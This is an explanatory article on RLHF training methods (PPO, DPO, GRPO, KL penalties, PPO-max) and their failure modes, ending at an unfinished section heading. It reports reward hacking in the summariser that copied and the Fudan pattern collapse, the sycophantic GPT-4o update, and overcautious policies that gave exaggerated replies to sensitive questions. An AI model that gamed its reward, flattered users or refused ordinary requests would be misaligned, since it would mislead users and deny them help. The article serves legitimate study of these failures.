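# Training instability and odd behaviour in reinforcement learning from human feedback

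## How RLHF works and where it can fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that people easily recognise but struggle to write down as a rule, such as tact or a useful level of detail. Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, then to summarising text. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

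A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Its first and largest round of training, on text from the web, teaches it only to continue a text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only this first round of training, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further rounds of training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

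Those further rounds are called post-training. RLHF is the part of post-training in which the model produces an answer, the answer is given a numerical score, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers.

### From written examples to a reward model

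Most later work starts from the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model trained on roughly 13,000 prompts to reproduce such answers token by token. The resulting model is the starting point for the policy. Developers also keep a frozen copy of it, the *reference model*, to measure how far the policy later drifts.

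Writing example answers is slow, and people usually find it easier to pick the better of two. In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. These comparisons overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

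The preference labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic found that their researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on average. So even a reward model that copied one labeller perfectly would differ from another on more than a quarter of the pairs.

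The reward model itself is a language model with a different last layer, which gives a single number for a prompt and an answer in place of probabilities for the next token. (A newer kind, the generative reward model, writes its verdict as text.) To connect the numbers to human choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

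$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(B)-r(A)\big)}$$

Equal scores give answer A a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. For each labelled pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss.

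Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' written answers averaged zero. Gaps are also all that matter in Elo, the chess rating system that developers use to compare whole models by their wins and losses in front of human judges. According to Bai and colleagues, a gap of 1 reward point is equivalent to about 174 Elo points, and with a gap of either size the stronger side wins about 73% of the time. An Elo rating is meaningful only within the pool of contestants it came from.

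A reward model also learns whatever swayed the labellers, good or bad. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, although Anthropic had told them that lying is not helpful. The reward models had a related weakness. In one test, a person asked how the US presidential election works, and the reward models strongly favoured a fluent explanation with wrong numbers over an answer that admitted ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written both answers by hand, and the reward models had probably not seen such text before, so the test is weak evidence about their average accuracy, but it does reveal the sort of gap that an optimiser can find.

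### The objective: reward minus drift

In the third stage the policy trains against the reward model's score, with a deduction for moving away from the reference model:

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own answers. Its unit is the nat. A KL of 100 nats on answers of 200 tokens is half a nat per token, which means that the policy typically gives its chosen tokens about 1.65 times the probability that the reference model would.

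According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the deduction is meant to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop the policy from narrowing to a single high-scoring answer.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001 and typically saw a KL below 100. At a KL of 100, the penalty is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 reward points, and by the Bradley-Terry formula a gap of 0.1 moves a preference from 50% to 52.5%. They thought the penalty probably had very little effect for most of training and might be unnecessary. Other teams have set $\beta$ far higher. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes runs with a coefficient of 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models, which benefited from a weaker penalty. At 0.05, the same KL of 100 would lower the reward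 by 5 points. Such comparisons are rough, because reward models differ in the spread of their scores, and some implementations average the KL over tokens while others sum it over the answer.

The policy that maximises this objective exactly is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores one point higher than another, its relative probability is multiplied by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, by about 485 million when $\beta$ is 0.05, and by $e^{1000}$ when $\beta$ is 0.001. A small penalty would therefore hardly restrain a policy trained all the way to this optimum. With such a penalty, the policy stays near its starting point mostly because developers stop training before then.

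### One update with PPO

Both the OpenAI and the Anthropic work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this third stage. PPO needs no new human labels. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts from customers and used the reward model to score the responses.

An update starts with *rollouts*, the answers that the policy writes to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the KL penalty is subtracted token by token. Suppose one answer ends up with 2.0 points. That total may be excellent for a hard prompt but poor for an easy one, so PPO needs a baseline to compare it with. It therefore trains another network, the *value model* or critic, to predict the reward that the policy will earn from a given point in the answer. If the value model predicted 1.2, the answer did 0.8 better than predicted, and this difference is the *advantage*. Practical versions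 combine several such differences along the answer to reduce noise. A positive advantage is a reason to make the tokens more probable, and a negative one is a reason to make them less probable.

The danger lies in the size of the step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to reuse each batch of rollouts for several steps, because fresh data is expensive, and noted that with the plain method this often causes "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy works with the ratio $\rho$ between a token's probability under the policy now and its probability when the policy wrote the rollout. For an advantage $A$, the quantity to maximise is

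$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ at, say, 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of 0.8. Raising the probability to 0.12 brings $\rho$ to 1.2 and the expression to 0.96. Raising it further to 0.15 still gives 0.96, so there is nothing more to gain. For a token with a negative advantage the incentive runs out at 0.08 in the same way. The minimum makes the rule lopsided on purpose: if a bad token has become *more* probable, the clip does not apply and the full penalty stays in force.

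Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version that used a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a very poor result on one task. The networks were tiny compared with language models, so the scores do not transfer to them, but the ranking explains why clipping became the default.

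*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that the clip removes the incentive to move the ratio further but doesn't limit the ratio or the KL divergence itself. Because all tokens share the same parameters, a step that suits one token can push another's ratio well past the boundary. The clip also doesn't replace the KL penalty. It compares the policy with a slightly earlier version of itself, while the penalty compares it with the frozen reference model. With the clip alone, the policy could still move very far from the reference model in small steps.

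### What DPO and GRPO change

PPO uses four large networks: the policy, reference model, reward model and value model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the last two. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution above, in which the reward determines the best policy, and inverted it so that any policy implies a reward for each answer. This reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards, so the policy can be trained directly on the labelled pairs with the reward model's own loss. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 nats relative to the reference model and lowers the rejected answer's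 by 5, the implied reward gap is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the predicted probability of the preference is 73%. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy's implied reward ranks in the wrong order; a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Plain DPO never samples from the policy during training, so as the policy changes, the answers in the data become less representative of what it would produce. Online DPO addresses this by sampling new answers as training proceeds.

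Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the sampling but drops the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on training a model for mathematics, introduced the method. A value model is usually about as large as the policy, and its task is hard because it must predict accurately at every token but the only score arrives at the last one. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in DeepSeek's runs. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the reward model, because two answers with rewards of 2.01 and 2.00 get the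 same advantages, +1 and −1, as two answers with rewards of 3 and 1. If all the answers in a group score the same, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from their rewards. GRPO also moves the KL term out of the reward and into the loss, with a coefficient of 0.04.

### RLHF beside checkable rewards in 2026

Some tasks don't need a model of human preferences. A program can check a maths answer against the known result, or run code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the results of these checks as the reward. Lambert divides post-training in 2026 into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (which includes RLHF) and RLVR, and describes RLHF as now just one part of the process, mainly shaping style and subtler preferences that are hard to measure.

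InstructGPT centred on RLHF, but later recipes added RLVR. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning and about a million preference pairs, followed by a small RLVR run on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 gave the largest role to RLVR. According to Lambert, it began with over 100,000 filtered samples of reasoning, ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems until the gains levelled off, fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, and ended with a mixed stage in which preference reward models scored the general requests. Several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models and then distil them into one. The final model generates its own answers and learns from the probabilities that the specialists assign to them. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten each. Practice varies a good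 deal, and the companies behind the leading closed models do not publish their full recipes.

Training on human preferences and training on checkable rewards use much of the same machinery. Manning, the book's publisher, says in its summary of the reinforcement learning chapter that the same family of algorithms underlies reasoning training at larger scale, and that methods such as GRPO make PPO's way of estimating advantages less central. A checkable reward leaves less room for error about what a good answer is, but doesn't by itself make the optimiser more stable.

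### Three kinds of failure

An RLHF run can fail because the *optimiser becomes unstable*. Updates grow too large or point in bad directions, and the policy may collapse into repetition, nonsense or one stock answer to every prompt. Bai and colleagues stopped some of their runs early because of instability and found that smaller policies were generally harder to keep stable. They think this is probably because the comparison data came from models with 52 billion parameters, so text from much smaller policies was unlike what the reward models had been trained on. Most remedies for instability involve changing the step sizes, clipping, value model or starting point.

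In other runs the optimiser works but the reward is wrong. The score climbs smoothly while the answers stop improving or get worse. Tuning the optimiser doesn't help, because a better one only maximises the wrong reward faster. Bai and colleagues tested for this problem by splitting their comparison data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one and used the other only as a check. The two models' scores agreed closely at first, but beyond about 150,000 training samples the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. This is overoptimisation, and the check may well understate it, because two reward models trained on the same pool of labels can share errors. The training curve can look normal throughout. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made OpenAI's chatbot flatter its users to an alarming degree, came from a run that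 looked healthy on the company's metrics, according to Lambert in *Lecture 9*.

The remaining kind is a *rewarded habit that spreads* to places where nobody wanted it. The same parameters produce every answer, so a habit rewarded on some prompts can appear on others, even when the original reward was sensible. Early in Anthropic's project, many policies gave the same exaggerated replies to all remotely sensitive questions. They recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure, which is decent advice for a person in crisis but tiresome for someone with a minor complaint.

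Bai and colleagues traced the habit to an imbalance between two goals. Refusing harmful requests is much easier to learn than being helpful, because the policy only has to recognise the request and decline. When they scored the two kinds of prompt separately, the policy's harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of the data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the normal range. Their data collection made the problem worse. On the harmlessness prompts, crowdworkers had picked the *more harmful* answer at each turn so that the conversation could go on and expose further weaknesses. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but, after the first turn, no examples of a thoughtful reply to a bad request.

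This failure is not sharply distinct from a wrong reward, and Bai and colleagues write of over-optimising for harmlessness. The distinction is still useful because it changes where to look for the problem. An average score over all prompts can rise while a habit spreads from one subject to another, so someone has to check for this by reading answers on subjects where the habit is out of place. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by increasing the share of ordinary requests for help among the prompts, without changing the optimiser. Some of the therapy advice remained in the finished models.

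## A reversed reward at OpenAI and collapsing PPO runs at Fudan

In 2019, a misplaced minus sign reversed the reward when OpenAI was applying RLHF to GPT-2. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version with 774 million parameters to continue excerpts from books in a positive and happy way. The policy read 32 to 64 tokens of an excerpt and wrote 24 more. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. When the code was correct, labellers preferred the policy trained with 5,000 of these choices to the starting model on 88% of the excerpts.

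### How two sign errors produced fluent text

For a single answer, the RLHF objective is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose that a bug reverses the sign of the whole expression. The policy then maximises

$$-r(x,y) + \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Both terms now push the policy the wrong way. It gains by writing text with low scores, but it gains far more by drifting, and its best strategy is to always write one string that the reference model would almost never write. If each of the string's 24 tokens has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model, the log ratio is 24 × 13.8, or about 332 nats. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this adds about 33 points to the reward. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores on the starting model's text had a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between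 a cheerful sentence and a gloomy one is tiny compared with 33 points, and the policy would write gibberish. Even with the correct sign on the reward, one of their policies that trained without any KL penalty wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

The bug at OpenAI crept in when the team reorganised its code. Besides reversing the reward, it reversed the sign of the KL penalty. In effect the penalty's sign changed twice, once along with everything else and once on its own, and so came out right:

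$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A policy that maximises this expression still writes natural English, but of whatever kind the reward model scores lowest.

OpenAI told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, and not to choose them even if their mood was positive. The reward model therefore gave explicit text very low scores. Because the reward was reversed, the policy soon wrote only explicit text, rather than sad text, even when the excerpt was innocent.

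The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. Automatic checks on the usual quantities would probably not have helped, because the KL penalty was working, the text was fluent and the optimiser was raising the reward it received. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line. In the project's online runs, labellers rated samples from the current policy throughout training, so they could have seen such text long before the researchers did. The team also used these runs to collect comparisons between the current policy and the starting model. With a reversed reward, the policy's share of wins should fall towards zero, and a program could use that share alone to decide when to stop the run.

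### A summariser that copied

The same team trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, with 60,000 labels for each task. The signs were correct in these runs. Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles.

These results were suspiciously good. When the team examined the summaries, it found that the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. It did copy selectively. Its summaries opened with the article's first three words for 78% of news articles overall, but for only 1.4% of those that began with a label such as "Winner:". A baseline that copied the first three sentences beat the trained policy on 55% of the Reddit posts and 60% of the news articles.

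Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. They told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but gave them no instructions about copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. When they checked 30 summaries from each task, the copying policy made only supported claims in 26 summaries on one task and 29 on the other. A policy that first learned from human-written summaries and then went through RLHF copied much less, but only 11 and 20 of its summaries, respectively, were accurate.

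Accuracy alone doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The authors suspect that many labellers checked mainly for copying, because that is quick. The agreement figures for the Reddit task fit this. Two labellers picked the same summary out of four 46% of the time, an author and a labeller 38%, and two authors 61%. On the happy continuations, by contrast, labellers agreed with the authors slightly more than with each other. The margins of error are too wide to confirm the explanation, but this pattern would appear if the labellers shared a shortcut that the authors didn't use.

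The team blamed the online set-up for their failure to catch the problem. New labels were fed into the reward model almost at once, so by the time a quality check identified a careless worker, some of that worker's choices were already in the training data. They planned to collect labels in batches and freeze the reward model while the policy trained.

### Collapsed runs with plain PPO

Neither of OpenAI's cases involved an unstable optimiser. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) from Fudan University and ByteDance studied why PPO runs on language models so often failed.

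Their policy and reference models each had 7 billion parameters. Both started from OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of Meta's LLaMA with extra training on Chinese text, which the team fine-tuned on a million examples of instructions and answers. For the reward model, hired annotators compared 39,000 pairs of Chinese answers. The value model began as a copy of the reward model. The team then ran PPO on 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. They also built an English reward model from 160,000 of Anthropic's published comparisons.

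The reward models had weaknesses that a policy could exploit. Among the Chinese test pairs where the models disagreed most with the human choices, the higher-scoring answer was notably longer and often contained invented facts. Among the English ones, confident false answers outscored honest replies that asked for more information. Accuracy on test pairs was also a poor guide to how well a reward model would work in training. Accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but a reward model taken from that point gave unsatisfactory results with PPO, even though it was about as accurate as one trained for a full pass over the data.

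With a plain version of PPO, the reward rose and the training losses converged smoothly, but the answers did not improve to match, according to both human judges and GPT-4. The policy had learned patterns that earned unusually high scores, and it used them everywhere. Zheng and colleagues call this *pattern collapse*.

The reward curve could not show the collapse because the reward model was giving high scores to bad answers. The average also did not show how the spread of scores changed. On a validation set, the distribution kept its shape while training was stable but grew a long tail after the collapse. For example, if 90 out of 100 answers stay at 1 point and the other 10 jump to 6, the average rises from 1 to 1.5 although most answers are no better.

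The policy and value losses also don't show whether the answers are good. PPO's policy loss depends on the advantages, which are close to zero if the policy writes the same sort of answer every time and the value model predicts its score correctly. Both losses then stabilise, even if the answers are bad. Smooth losses therefore show that the value model has learned to predict the scores of the policy's answers.

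### KL divergence, perplexity and answer length

Zheng and colleagues compared good and bad runs to find measurements that distinguished them. They chose three that don't use the reward model's score: KL divergence from the reference model, perplexity and average answer length.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If the policy typically gives its chosen tokens a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4, and at a probability of 0.8 it is 1.25. The team measured the policy's perplexity on its own answers, so a low value means that the policy gives high probability to the tokens it chooses. In the collapsed run, perplexity fell because the policy kept repeating a few patterns. The KL divergence rose at the same time because the reference model, the policy's starting copy, would rarely have produced those patterns. Falling perplexity combined with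 rising KL divergence probably means that the policy's output has narrowed in this way.

The collapsed policy also gave longer answers to everything, which fits the reward model's bias towards long answers. Length is the easiest of these measurements to take because it needs no model, but it is ambiguous on its own. Length and perplexity changed in much the same way early in all of the team's runs, including the stable ones, and the team suspects a bias in the reward model. Healthy runs can also make answers shorter. The Nvidia recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts RLHF before mathematics training because RLHF makes answers less wordy and repetitive. A steady change in length is a reason to read samples, and is more worrying if KL and perplexity also move away from their earlier values.

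The Fudan team chose these signals after seeing which runs had failed, so the signals show what accompanied this collapse but don't give a threshold for stopping the next run.

### Limiting the rewards and the advantages

The team then changed PPO one component at a time. They ran these tests on a random subset of the prompts and stopped each run once they could compare the methods, so the curves are better evidence about stability than about final quality.

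The Fudan team first tried *reward scaling*, which divides each reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation. It made no visible difference. Scaling shrinks a suspiciously high score and an ordinary one by the same factor, so the high score keeps the same relative advantage.

*Reward normalisation and clipping* goes further. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and then cuts off anything beyond a limit $\delta$:

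$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right)$$

If past rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, answers scoring 2, 5 and 15 become 0.5, 2 and 7 before clipping. With $\delta$ at 0.3, all three are clipped to 0.3, so finding the pattern that scores 15 earns no extra reward. The reward also no longer distinguishes the answer scoring 5 from the one scoring 2. A looser limit keeps that distinction but makes the reward easier to exploit.

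Clipping at 0.3 kept training stable for a while, but the monitoring signals still rose slowly, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that the policy would collapse if training continued. Looser limits gave higher rewards in the second half of the run, but not better human ratings. They recommend combining a fairly loose limit with some other constraint.

*Advantage normalisation and clipping* applies the same operation later, after the value model's prediction has entered the calculation, using the mean and standard deviation of a small batch. A strict limit had much the same effect as clipping the reward, because it also stops one extreme score from dominating an update, but the right limit was harder to find. Combining several of these operations could make training worse, and the Fudan team advises against doing so freely. Limits on the advantages conflicted with limits on the value model's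 loss.

### The KL penalty and other limits on the policy

The token-level KL penalty had the clearest effect. The main test used a coefficient of 0.05. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the log ratio is 4.5 nats and the penalty is about 0.22 points. A stock passage of 20 such tokens receives a total penalty of about 4.5 points, which is large relative to a normalised reward. Unlike clipping, the penalty grows as the policy favours the pattern more strongly.

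Runs with the KL penalty remained stable for longer, and answers improved while the KL divergence stayed close to zero. Weaker penalties led to higher rewards and more drift. Training still fluctuated at the start with every coefficient tested.

Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, had thought their much weaker penalty hardly mattered. Both results can be right, because the reward scales were different and a policy with 7 billion parameters may need a stronger penalty than Anthropic's largest ones, which had 52 billion.

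Changing the limit at which PPO clips the probability ratio had little effect on the results, and it did not stabilise training as the KL penalty did. Since limiting single steps helped so much less than penalising total drift, the policy probably collapsed through many modest steps towards text that the reward model overrated. The wrong reward was therefore a large part of what looked like an optimisation problem.

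The team tried two other restraints on the policy. The first was an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many tokens. It could work, but it needed a cap, and changing that cap by only 10% made training fail. The team also tried calculating PPO's probability ratios against the reference model throughout, instead of against the recent policy that had generated the rollouts. By itself, this caused fluctuations late in training. Combined with the KL penalty, it made the run smoother but the final policy worse.

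### Where the value model starts

The policy had to start from a supervised fine-tuned model, because otherwise its language ability deteriorated badly during PPO. The choice of starting point for the value model was less clear.

Developers had often copied the reward model to make the value model, although a reward model isn't trained to judge unfinished answers. OpenAI avoided 175-billion-parameter reward models for InstructGPT partly because unstable training made them poor starting points for a value model. Zheng and colleagues compared a copy of the reward model with a copy of the supervised model and got similar results from both. Training the value model by itself before PPO began improved stability, because the first policy updates then used better advantage estimates.

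*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) found a much larger effect in long chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Starting the value model from the reward model made the answers shorter, until the policy could no longer reason at length. A reward model tends to give unfinished text low scores, and the scores are lower the earlier the text breaks off. For example, an answer might finally earn 1 point, while the value model predicts 0.2 near the beginning and 0.9 near the end. If the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction, early tokens get 0.8 and late tokens get 0.1, even though they belong to the same good answer. Training then favours early tokens over late ones, and the answers shrink.

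The remedy is again to train the value model first. A fixed policy writes answers, the value model learns to predict the rewards they earn, and PPO starts only when the prediction error is low. *VAPO* (2025) uses the same procedure. The results probably differ from Fudan's because of answer length, since a bias that depends on position does more damage in a long chain of reasoning. The 2025 experiments also took their rewards from an automatic checker, so a value model copied from the reward model started out predicting the wrong kind of reward.

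### The PPO-max recipe and what remains of it

Zheng and colleagues combined the choices that had worked and called the result PPO-max. It works as follows:

- It normalises and clips rewards, using a running record of their mean and variance, and then subtracts the token-level KL penalty.
- The value model starts as a copy of the reward model and trains by itself before PPO begins.
- PPO uses only a small store of recent rollouts, and limits the size of the gradient and the value model's loss.
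- Ordinary pretraining text contributes to the policy's loss, as in InstructGPT, to protect general language ability.

The team trained with this recipe for 10,000 steps without a collapse. Annotators preferred the PPO-max policy on English harmlessness prompts 62% of the time and the supervised model 5%. The margin was smaller on helpfulness, at 44% to 30%. Scores on a Chinese multiple-choice exam fell after PPO, although training on pretraining text made the drop smaller. The team had concentrated on stability and had not studied how its findings change with model size. It also still had no measurement it could take during training to predict final quality.

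Most of these choices were still in use in 2025 and 2026, though seldom all together. Ratio clipping remains standard, and *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) gives 0.2 as the typical limit. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a second limit for tokens with a negative advantage. With ordinary clipping, a token with an advantage of −1 that has become ten times as probable contributes a loss of 10. The second limit caps this loss at 3, so a single token can't dominate the update.

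Reward normalisation is also still in use. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes RLHF runs on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Before training, the team ran the initial policy over all the prompts to estimate the mean and standard deviation of its rewards, and used these to normalise rewards during training. The runs had a KL penalty of 0.01 or 0.02, and the team tracked the average reward and the KL per token to look for reward hacking and instability.

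The KL penalty remains common where the reward comes from a learned model. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) subtracts it from the reward and also describes stopping an update early if the KL divergence passes a threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives settings for TRL, a widely used training library, in which the coefficient starts at 0.05 and is then adjusted to bring the KL towards a target of 6. The settings also clip the value model's predictions and normalise rewards.

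Automatic adjustment of the KL coefficient goes back at least to the 2019 work at OpenAI. Runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so Ziegler and colleagues raised the coefficient by up to 2% per update when the KL was above its target and lowered it when the KL was below.

Developers more often leave out the KL penalty when a program checks the answers. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping* switches off both the KL term and the entropy bonus, and *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) treats the KL term as an addition that RLHF needs to limit overoptimisation. Leaving the penalty out makes sense because drifting far from the reference model is less dangerous when the reward stays accurate there. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) keeps a per-token penalty in its PPO experiments on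 reasoning.

The value model has changed most. GRPO doesn't use one. PPO-max starts its value model from the reward model, but PPO implementations that still have one often start it from the supervised model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

### Telling a training failure from a serving fault

A chatbot can produce nonsense even if its training went well. Training sets the model's parameters, and serving software then uses them to calculate the probability of each next token and draw one at random. An error at this stage can look much like a collapsed policy to users.

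On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to answer users with nonsensical sequences of words. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the problem to a change meant to improve the user experience. Inference kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic, gave incorrect results on some configurations of graphics chips, so the model selected slightly wrong numbers for its tokens. According to OpenAI's log, the company announced that it had identified the issue seven minutes after announcing that it was investigating. A software fix had ChatGPT operating normally by the next day, far sooner than retraining a large model would have allowed.

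Anthropic's Claude models had less obvious trouble in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests, but a routine change in load balancing on 29 August raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Some users were affected more than others, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to stay on it for follow-up messages.

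A misconfiguration on 25 August caused some servers with Google's TPU chips to give high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was a compiler bug in the step that selects the most probable tokens. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different tokens as the most probable, so the best candidate was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had introduced a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it removed the workaround, believing that it had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper error in a fast approximate method for finding the top tokens. That error appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and even turning on debugging tools could change it.

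Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial deployments to small groups missed the problems. Claude often recovers from an isolated wrong token, so a benchmark score may hardly change. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change.

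These accounts suggest several ways to tell a training fault from a serving fault. A trained habit is stored in the parameters, so it should appear at a similar rate wherever correct software runs the same model. If the trouble affects only one type of chip or one cloud platform, the serving software is the more likely cause. Two of Anthropic's three bugs did not affect the third-party platforms. A serving fault also tends to follow a software deployment, while a training fault appears when new parameters are introduced. A direct test is to restore the old software while keeping the parameters.

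Perplexity could provide another test, although neither company describes using it this way. Engineers could run a copy of the model on software they trust and calculate the probability it assigns to a strange answer. A collapsed policy assigns high probability to its stock phrases, which lowers its perplexity, while a correct copy of Claude would assign very low probability to a stray Thai word in an English answer.

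Some changes in behaviour come from the product around a model rather than from its parameters or arithmetic. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding product to three changes in the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session, and a new instruction limited the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression from that instruction, but one later evaluation showed a 3% drop. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, so running the same task through both the product and the interface would help to locate a fault of this kind.

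In reinforcement learning, the generation software used for serving also produces the rollouts for training. If its probabilities differ from those the training software calculates, the error enters the updates, as happened with large mixture-of-experts policies.

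## How OpenAI and Anthropic chose the size of their reward models in 2022

In 2022, OpenAI trained its largest InstructGPT policy against a much smaller reward model, while Anthropic used reward models at least as large as the policies they scored. OpenAI trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters against a single 6-billion-parameter reward model, so the largest policy was 29 times the size of its reward model. Anthropic trained seven policies, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in another, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size.

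| | OpenAI (InstructGPT) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 1.3B, 6B and 175B | Seven sizes from 13M to 52B |
| Reward models | 6B for every policy | 52B for every policy, or the same size as the policy |
| Human comparisons | Rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts | About 140,000 pairs in the main dataset |
| Passes over the comparisons | One | One |
| KL coefficient | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Longest answer in training | About 1,000 tokens | 32 tokens in the tests of reward models, 128 in other runs |

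### Why OpenAI kept to 6B

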